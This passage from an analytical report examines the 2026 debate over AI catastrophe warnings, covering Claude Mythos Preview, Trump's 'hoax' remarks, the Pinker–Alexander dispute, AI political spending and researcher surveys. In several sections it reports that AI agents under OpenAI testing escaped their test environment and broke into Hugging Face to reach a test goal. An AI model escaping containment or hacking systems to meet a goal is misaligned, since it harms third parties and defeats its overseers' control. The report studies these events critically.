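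No leading company took the six-month break the letter called for. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a new AI company in the same month. Governments responded more than the companies did. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Political interest then faded, and in February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

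The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how people moved on and began using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. Everyday uses like these were the evidence most people had about AI, though they are poor evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

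Critics immediately remembered GPT-2. LeCun dismissed the drama as self-delusion, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the announcement was overblown. The security firm AISLE objected more specifically, reporting that small, freely available models could spot some of the same flaws when given the relevant piece of code. This weakened the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, although finding that code among millions of lines is a large part of the work.

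Unlike in 2019, outsiders could check much of the warning. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company's network from beginning to end in three attempts out of ten. No model it had tested before had done this even once. In a single update, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that the model had helped find. The central claim, that the model was unusually good at finding flaws, therefore held up. The number of repairs does not show how many attacks the restriction prevented.

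### "The whole thing is a hoax"

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more such incidents. The CNA article *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the companies often disclosed them weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out.

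When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned that AI could kill everyone. Philip Ball points out in Prospect that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made that case in a 2014 book. Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that an estimate of a more than 10% chance of this happening within a decade was "not unreasonable".

President Donald Trump replied on 14 September. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put him on speakerphone in front of thousands of technology investors and founders in Los Angeles. Trump told them that the robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He also said that "we have to be careful", which IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a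 'Hoax'* includes but most of his critics left out.

A week later he gave a reason, writing that the people warning about AI were the same people who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming", and that this had not happened. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes the post and points out that Trump's other claim, that the Earth is cooling, is false.

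The comparison has other faults. The "twelve years" became famous after a 2018 United Nations report said that emissions had to fall steeply by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. The report did not predict that everyone would be dead by then. Some politicians did talk as if the world would end, but even that deadline has not passed. Trump also named nobody who had made both predictions, and computer scientists such as Hinton are not known for climate forecasts.

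The computer scientist Cal Newport rejected the warnings on different grounds, arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to build a superintelligent system. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, written before Coxon's resignation, called the feared scenario a science-fiction trope and added that AI might help people survive other dangers, for example by speeding up vaccine design. That possible benefit is a reason to want some AI, but it doesn't show that any particular system is safe.

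Senator Ted Cruz opposed a pause on AI, but he should not be counted among the people who dismiss AI warnings. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* quotes him calling Coxon's words "scary as hell" and a pause "an impossible endeavor", because China would not pause.

Trump's own government soon took up some of AI's risks. At its first meeting in October, his AI task force agreed to address risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that it also planned a way for companies to give the government early warning of breaches. It discussed no new laws. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for a report on AI's risks and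 opportunities. On 12 November it met again and discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

IBTimes UK presents the November meeting as if it refuted the "hoax" claim. The two can be consistent, since a person can believe that AI agents break into computers and still think it absurd that the agents will take over the world. But Trump had called the whole thing a hoax, and a month later control of AI models was on his task force's agenda.

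### Did the warners cry wolf?

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem because companies keep releasing new systems and the world has not ended. In the same discussion, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

Guo's history is doubtful. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric cables after one killed a repairman in public, but neither fear was about the end of humanity. Even Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which argues that modern societies are too drawn to ideas of technological doom, finds no popular predictions of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. The nearest thing was a later worry among intellectuals that coal would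 run out.

Later predictions make a better case for the sceptics. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, cites a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and claims from the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain four billion people. The population is now about eight billion. These forecasts failed badly, but partly because plant breeders developed far more productive wheat and rice, so the failure doesn't show that population growth had posed no danger. That doesn't vindicate the forecasters, many of whom had called for fewer births and had not expected harvests to improve.

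The political scientist John Mueller wrote about "cosmic alarmism" in a September 2026 essay. He had argued for years that Americans exaggerate threats such as terrorism. Terrorists did kill far fewer people in the United States after 2001 than many officials had feared. But the government also spent heavily on stopping them, and it is debatable how much that spending reduced the number of deaths.

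Repeated failed predictions of disaster by other people are a reason to demand good evidence from the next person who makes one, but they can't settle whether she is right. It is fairer to judge people who warn about AI by their own predictions. This requires treating claims about an existing model or a fixed date differently from probabilities about future systems.

Some warnings about existing models have proved wrong, including the one about GPT-2 and the widespread warning that fake videos and other AI-generated material would swamp the 2024 elections. Meta reported afterwards that such material made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers found on its platforms during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in saying so, but independent researchers in Britain also found no clear evidence that AI fakes had changed the result there. Both warnings were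 about people misusing the tools available at the time, and neither predicted extinction. The claim about Mythos Preview, also about an existing model, largely held up.

Proposed rules are harder to classify. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed strict duties for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations because they might threaten humanity if seriously misaligned. Meta had already published a model above that limit, and no catastrophe followed. The limit now looks far too low, but a rule isn't a forecast, just as a speed limit outside a school doesn't predict that every fast driver will hit a child. People who propose such rules could avoid some later ridicule by stating how likely they think the harm is.

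Most of the dates given in warnings about AI have not yet arrived. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to become more intelligent than people within five to 20 years, or by 2043 at the latest. Coxon's date is the end of the decade. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that forecasts of human-level AI within two or three years "don't even pass the sniff test", but he drafted that sentence in the summer of 2025, so those forecasts run until 2027 or 2028. He still thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even ten or 20 years would not be long. He fears that people will have stopped listening by the time really capable AI arrives.

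Marcus also quotes Casey Mock, a technology policy writer, who says the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". As his main example, he argues that these people imagined uncontrollable machines but failed to consider what officials would do with AI after hearing that it would decide the course of history. In his account, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pressed Anthropic to allow military uses that it considered unsafe, and turned to OpenAI when the company refused. This is a fair criticism of the community's political judgement, but it has little bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, and a government that pushes aside a cautious company might make it more dangerous.

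Probabilities about future systems are the hardest to test. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, and a listener thinks this estimate is as likely to be correct as the view that there is no danger at all. If ten years pass without extinction, the listener's confidence in the estimate should fall only from 50% to 47%.

Critics can't refute a forecast of AI catastrophe that is compatible with almost any number of peaceful years. This is a real weakness, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain about it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three work at Mechanize, a company that its critics accuse of helping to destroy the world, and they say they have no standard argument to answer because no single text unites the people who worry about AI safety. But the charge of crying wolf relies on the peaceful years as proof that the forecast was wrong, and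 they can't prove that if the forecast allows for them.

Warnings about AI can be judged by smaller predictions that would come true earlier. People who gave these warnings had long said that an AI system could do harm without being malicious, because it might break rules to reach a goal that people had given it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal that humans had set for a test. The attack matched the prediction, but this was a limited success, because a system that hacks a company to do well in a test is still very far from one that can defeat humanity.

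People who call for calm should face the same test. Reassurance can fail too, and commentators seem to keep fewer lists of it.

### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, has tried to compile such a list for Pinker. When Alexander challenged him to a debate in September 2026, Pinker declined and answered in writing. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepted that the dangers of AI were real but argued that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

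Pinker conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Decoder. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, but thinks careful engineering, independent oversight and legal liability will do more to address them than stories of extinction, which in his view confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

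Alexander replied by listing times when, he says, Pinker had doubted that AI would get much better. The first was in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 both joined an argument about whether larger models would learn to solve problems such as how many trophies are on a table after one is added to two. Alexander said they would, Pinker guessed they wouldn't, and the next model could solve that problem. In 2023 Pinker pointed to another failure on a simple task and doubted that progress would be exponential.

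They also disagree about what intelligence is. Pinker argues that it isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that words can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones. People might argue over whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. He also cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between AI models' test scores, so a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most others.

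Alexander has predicted AI progress better than Pinker, and Pinker has partly admitted it. But an AI system could surpass people at almost everything and still have no tendency to harm them, so correct predictions about trophies don't show whether it will. The summer's incidents are more relevant to that question than any test score.

According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), Pinker dismissed Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points". Reports of that estimate vary, from 20% in June to between 25 and 30% in November, and nobody can derive such a figure from past cases. But the exact number may not matter much, because a precaution worth taking at 5% is also worth taking at 20 or 30%. Pinker would therefore have to argue that the chance is tiny, not just uncertain.

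The scorn was mutual. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California forbids duels. In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on 23 November, Pinker insisted on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Robbins, in a parody written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, notes that the two men already agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

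### Y2K as an argument about AI

Sceptics use Y2K as an example of a panic over nothing. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) lists it first among the scares he compares to AI doom. He also suggests that someone planned the September panic and staged the incidents that set it off, though he admits that "there is no direct proof".

People who worry about AI draw the opposite lesson from Y2K. They say programmers worked for years to fix a real fault, and the public then decided there had never been one. The comparison can also support a position in between. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) appeared under the line "The nation needs to modernize, but safely".

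Y2K gives only limited support to either AI sceptics or those who warn of harm. Some vital systems did need the repairs, but countries that did little also came through well. Y2K is also a poor comparison with AI because engineers knew what was wrong with the software, how to correct it and on what date they would find out whether they had succeeded. AI has no such date after which a sceptic could say that the danger has passed.

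Programmers could explain the absence of a Y2K catastrophe by saying they had fixed the problem. Many of those who fear superintelligence can't explain the absence of an AI catastrophe so far that way, because they say nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. By their own account, the better explanation is that today's systems aren't capable enough to cause one.

### Whether the summer's incidents earned the warners credit

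Some influential people did change their position after the attack on Hugging Face. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, he cited the attack as one reason he had become more worried. The journalist Jesse Singal also treated the attack as a sign that the threats were growing, and in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* he connects it to the old argument that a machine could kill people without malice. Trump's task force spent a meeting on attacks by AI agents, which it is unlikely to have done if none had happened.

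But Amodei had been worried about AI for years, so his case is weak evidence that incidents persuade sceptics. The timing also makes the attack weak evidence. It took place in July, and reporters described it in detail in August, but the big surge of public attention came only after Coxon's post in September. Noahpinion isn't sure why that post spread so far, and mentions the attack as one possible reason, along with an AI system's solution to a famous mathematical problem. The incidents may have prepared people to listen to Coxon, but they didn't produce the same reaction on their own.

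Many commentators take the incidents as proof of other problems. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* calls the breach "extremely bad" but blames poor computer security, and objects that the agents had not become sentient. Most warnings about AI don't depend on sentience, so that objection doesn't answer them. The point about security is reasonable, since better defences might have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) compares the breaches to accidents in the nuclear industry and concludes that AI companies need to do better, perhaps with some help from the police.

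These readings resemble how participants judged near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, where a manager's reputation did not suffer when luck saved the spacecraft. The attack did limited damage, and a reader could take it as a sign of worse to come or of a fault that engineers would now correct. An incident may also discredit both the technology and those who warned about it. When a company that has warned about AI loses control of its own agents, people may well conclude that it was right about the danger but trust it less.

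Marcus wrote about people who warn about AI both before and after the summer. In March he blamed them for overselling AI and called the companies "dodgy". In September, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of dangerous thinking inside the companies. The same month he complained about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and welcomed a senator's letter demanding that OpenAI explain its security lapses. The incidents gave him more reasons to criticize the companies but did little to improve his opinion of people who predict extinction.

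## Who gains from dismissing AI warnings and who gains from giving them

Gary Marcus accuses people who predict extinction of overselling AI, and part of his complaint is about who benefits from their warnings. People who defend the warnings make the same kind of complaint about their critics, many of whom have money in AI companies. Both sides are right that the other has something to gain. It is harder to show that this explains what people say, because many of those who know most about AI earn their living by building it or by working on its risks.

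### Money against AI rules

An investor in AI companies has a reason to hope the warnings are wrong. If a fund owns $1 billion of their shares and a year's delay would cut their value by 10%, it could sensibly spend several million dollars to prevent the delay.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws on AI. A super PAC is an American political committee that may accept unlimited donations to campaign independently for or against candidates. By the end of March 2026, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given Leading the Future $25 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million.

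The total is uncertain. Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in cash, according to the news site NOTUS. By April the claim had grown to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But in its filing with the Federal Election Commission, Leading the Future (2026) reported only $39.3 million in cash on 1 January and $25.2 million in receipts over the next three months. Its affiliates, which include a nonprofit that need not name its donors, probably held much of the rest. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, attributes the $125 million figure to official filings, but Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of the same filings, showed $80.8 million in late November, which is the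 safer minimum.

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's AI law and was running for Congress. The network spent $8.2 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. But Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

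Anthropic is the largest known donor on Public First's side. It gave $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, half of what the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The gift may still increase campaign spending indirectly, since the nonprofit can use it for other work and spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

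So rich opponents did not simply drown out warnings from people with little money. Still, blocking a law is easier than passing one, because a bill can fail in either house of Congress. Some opponents also spent far more than they gave to Leading the Future. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put the election giving of Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million, most of it for Republicans.

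The advertisements are poor evidence that money made voters dismiss the warnings, because many never mentioned AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future had funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First also funded ads that supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Politicians, however, could see how much money might be spent against a candidate who regulated AI. Political spending may therefore help explain why bills fail, but not why a columnist laughs at Jacob Coxon.

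Nobody seems to have tested whether people who stand to lose from AI rules dismiss the warnings more readily than equally well-informed people who don't, and the well-known cases are mixed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, called the warnings "made up", according to The Dossier, a newsletter that agrees with him. But Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have endorsed some of the warnings, though they could lose a lot from a long pause. Emily Bender dismisses talk of extinction and has no obvious stake in AI companies' profits. The industry is also divided. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

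### China and the status of caution

National rivalry gives politicians a different reason to play down the danger. In a post quoted by GZERO Media, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On this view, if the United States slowed down and China did not, Americans would lose no matter what happened with the AI itself.

This is an argument against a pause, and someone can accept it while believing that AI might kill everyone. Ted Cruz came close to that position when he called Coxon's words frightening and a pause impossible. But it is more comfortable to decide that there is no catastrophe ahead than to think that your country is racing towards one and can't risk stopping. Some politicians may dismiss the warnings for that reason, though this is only a guess about their psychology. Rivalry explains little about critics such as Bender, who don't want either country to win.

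People who urge caution inside AI companies have sometimes had little influence. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a lawyer named Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Scott Alexander repeats the story on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and adds that Brockman's side usually got its way. More generally, the philosopher Huw Price says in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that other parts of an organisation may resent the attention and resources that go to its safety team.

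Hedley was on the losing side of the argument, and one company's quarrels can't show how a whole field treats caution. The losing side also did well afterwards, since Amodei and his allies left to found Anthropic. Low status may explain why some engineers kept quiet in 2017, but it is a less convincing explanation of the public debate in 2026, when critics complained that journalists were too impressed by the people giving warnings.

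### What critics think the warners gain

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in GZERO Media, which he founded, that AI companies have two business reasons to sound alarmed. They want to create excitement before selling shares to the public, and claims that a product could destroy the world make it sound powerful. They are also struggling to finance and build enough data centres, so a general slowdown would suit them. Bremmer says company leaders exaggerate risks that are partly real, in some cases deliberately and in others "subconsciously". He wants an international body to govern AI, modelled on a central bank.

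The advertising argument is incomplete, because an investor who believes the warning must also consider that governments may stop the company from selling its best product. Researchers could check whether AI companies' valuations rose or fell after prominent warnings, but Bremmer offers no such evidence. His point about data centres is stronger. A company that can't expand quickly loses less by waiting, especially if its rivals have to wait too. That could explain why an executive who has worried about AI for years calls for a slowdown now.

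Bender and Philip Ball both object to the authority that journalists give to people from the industry. Ball writes in Prospect that journalists believe insiders whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and he quotes Bender's call for "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies. If Bender is right, even sincere warnings can give the companies authority, because the public comes to think that only their engineers understand the danger.

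Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, compare the fear of AI to a moral panic, in which public outrage far exceeds the harm done. In the classic cases, newspapers and politicians attack an outside group, such as a youth subculture. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the executives who sell AI stir up the panic themselves, because it makes their products seem powerful and draws attention away from the damage those products already do. They think even hostile protesters can help the companies by treating AI as a single unstoppable force. But calling the fear a panic assumes that it is out of proportion to the danger, which is the point in dispute.

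Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, argues that effective altruists are behind the AI safety movement and want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Sankar compares its followers to Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he would give away his cryptocurrency fortune to protect humanity and was later convicted of stealing billions of dollars from customers.

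Bankman-Fried's fraud is not evidence that other people who use similarly noble language are frauds. Sankar has interests of his own, since Palantir sells AI software. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, is one of Leading the Future's main backers, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money*.

The Dossier accuses Amodei and Altman of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. It predicts that safety rules would create a cartel because smaller companies could not afford to comply. JD Vance similarly suggested that the companies' requests for regulation might be a "Trojan horse". The mechanism is plausible. If safety tests cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 40% for one that brings in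 $50 million. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

OpenAI's president paid for a campaign against strict AI rules, which is hard to explain if those rules would protect OpenAI from competition. But weak rules can also serve large companies, for instance if a mild federal law overrides tougher state laws. Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state laws, and critics said Anthropic's draft bill would override too much. Citation Needed's *Networks* also notes critics' suspicion that Anthropic supports policies that would help its business. Testing that suspicion means reading each proposal and working out who would pay for it, and the answer may differ between proposals.

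Critics also disagree about what the warnings are supposed to achieve. In 2023 the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The Dossier says the same kind of talk is meant to bring about regulation. A company might want looser rules for its present products and stricter ones for its future rivals, but critics who say so need to explain which rules it is seeking.

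Some people who warn about AI may gain grants or an audience. The Dossier points out that Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds groups concerned with AI risk, was an early investor in Anthropic. Someone whose salary comes from such a donor has a reason to keep finding danger, although people who already fear AI are also more likely to apply for such jobs.

Talk of extinction may not be a good way to build a following. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that it had not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rose more when messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Coxon's post has since shown that a prediction of extinction can attract attention, but it is less certain that such a prediction can hold attention long enough to build a movement.

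### What Alexander's reply settles

In October 2026, Alexander answered the charge that AI warnings are a corporate plot. He argued that experts with no ties to big AI companies are as worried as those who work there, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first claim, he cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the views of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on modern AI. He also cites people who left AI companies, such as Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't show that outsiders are equally worried. That would require asking both groups the same questions. People who resign over safety are an especially poor sample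 for that comparison because their worry is why they left. Hinton also worked at Google until 2023, though he left so that he could speak more freely.

Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun, the third winner of the award, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. This hint about LeCun's motives is no better than the hints about Amodei's motives that Alexander rejects. LeCun was already mocking OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019, although he worked for Facebook then and so also had an interest in AI.

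Alexander's evidence about the leaders is more direct. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated superintelligence with other people worried about AI, and a record of the debate runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 podcast he discussed how to make competing AI developers cooperate on safety, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he helped start OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that governments should regulate it.

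These dates rule out the idea that the leaders made up the danger to sell shares in 2026. They are also good evidence that Amodei's call for cooperation did not begin as a scheme to protect Anthropic, since he held that view four years before the company existed.

But founders can sincerely support a safety law and still profit from it. A company whose founders have always believed in safety tests will already have staff to run them, so a law that requires the tests will cost it less than it costs a careless rival. Altman seems to have seen early on that people could fear AI and also make money from it. In June 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime there will be great companies".

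Someone who has feared AI since 2013 still decides when to publish an essay, how frightening to make it and which rules to recommend, and money may affect those decisions without the author noticing. Alexander's reply therefore doesn't refute Bremmer's charge of subconscious exaggeration. It also doesn't refute Bender's objection that insiders receive too much authority, which could be true even if they have always said what they believed.

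### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics also often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave AI companies' existing power untouched.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York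 Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, although the increase was not reliable when the third experiment used a ten-point scale.

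If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Instead, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not reliably change in the third. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. When they tried to replicate it in the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Across all groups in that experiment, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

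The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. Sympathy for people with those fears is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

So a few frightening headlines don't seem to make readers care less about biased software or lost jobs, at least straight afterwards. But it is easier for readers to worry about two problems than for a legislature to find time to debate both. Stilgoe's concern is about regulators, and the experiments did not measure how regulators spend their time or what newspapers leave out. Researchers could test this concern by checking whether committees that held hearings on extinction then held fewer on discrimination or surveillance.

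### When a motive is fair evidence

Someone's motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A locksmith who tells you that your lock is broken wants to sell you a new one, but the lock may still be broken, and you can check by trying the door.

A speaker's motive matters more when the listener can't check the warning herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An adviser with nothing to gain would warn her in 80% of cases where such a system is dangerous and in 10% of cases where it is safe. If he warns her, she should raise her estimate to about 67%. A company that profits from sounding alarmed might also warn her in 80% of the dangerous cases, but in 60% of the safe ones. Its warning should raise her estimate only to 25%. If the company would warn her equally often whether the system was dangerous or safe, her estimate should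 stay at 20%.

Even then, the company's motive gives her no reason to go below 20%. People who say a warning must be false because the speaker profits from it go too far, since a warning that would be given whether or not the danger was real isn't evidence either way. Likewise, if a chip seller would call AI safe whether or not it was, his saying so gives her no reason to relax.

A speaker's motive is fair evidence when listeners have to take his word for something, as with Coxon's claim about what executives say in private. It also gives listeners good reason to look for what the speaker has left out, or to ask who would pay for the rules he proposes. Motive should count for much less once outsiders can check the claim. For example, Anthropic had an interest in making Claude Mythos Preview sound formidable, but the flaws that Mozilla repaired were real.

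Price thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on whether the advice is credible. He has a stake in this because he co-founded a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, but his rule is sound, and it also protects critics of the warnings. Barnett and colleagues work at an AI company that would probably lose business if AI development were paused, but their complaint that predictions of doom are too hard to test would be just as strong if it came from someone with nothing to gain.

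## Surveys of how many people share the concern about AI

Surveys show that worry about AI is common among both researchers and the public, which contradicts the claim, sometimes made by people who warn about AI, that they are a small group. Surveys are weaker evidence against their claim that nearly everyone else dismisses them, because a person can tell a pollster that AI may destroy humanity and still find the people who warn about it tiresome.

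### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project run by Katja Grace, has conducted four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the most quoted question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

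Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered some version of this question gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median answer to the general version was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so someone who answers 10% may think extinction is much less likely.

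Researchers' estimates vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the middle 90% of answers from an earlier group of 1,321 who answered the general version ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16% but the median was only 5%, because a minority gave very high estimates. A journalist could truthfully report from the same answers that researchers on average see a one in six chance of catastrophe, or that at least half of them put it at 5% or less.

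The wording affects the answers too. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and one limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for a version about humans failing to control AI. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

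Wording matters even more for dates. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Since the phrasing changed their forecasts by 56 years, their estimates of the risk of extinction are probably imprecise too.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the wording for a different reason. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He gets some support from another survey, which let researchers name any main concern. Only 3% of more than 4,000 named existential risk. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher can believe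 extinction is possible and still worry more about something else.

### Who answered, and what they want done

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take the latest survey, and about 10% replied. The results exaggerate how common worry is if worried researchers were more likely to reply. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give a 10% chance of catastrophe, the true share would be about 28% rather than 51%, which is still too large to call a fringe.

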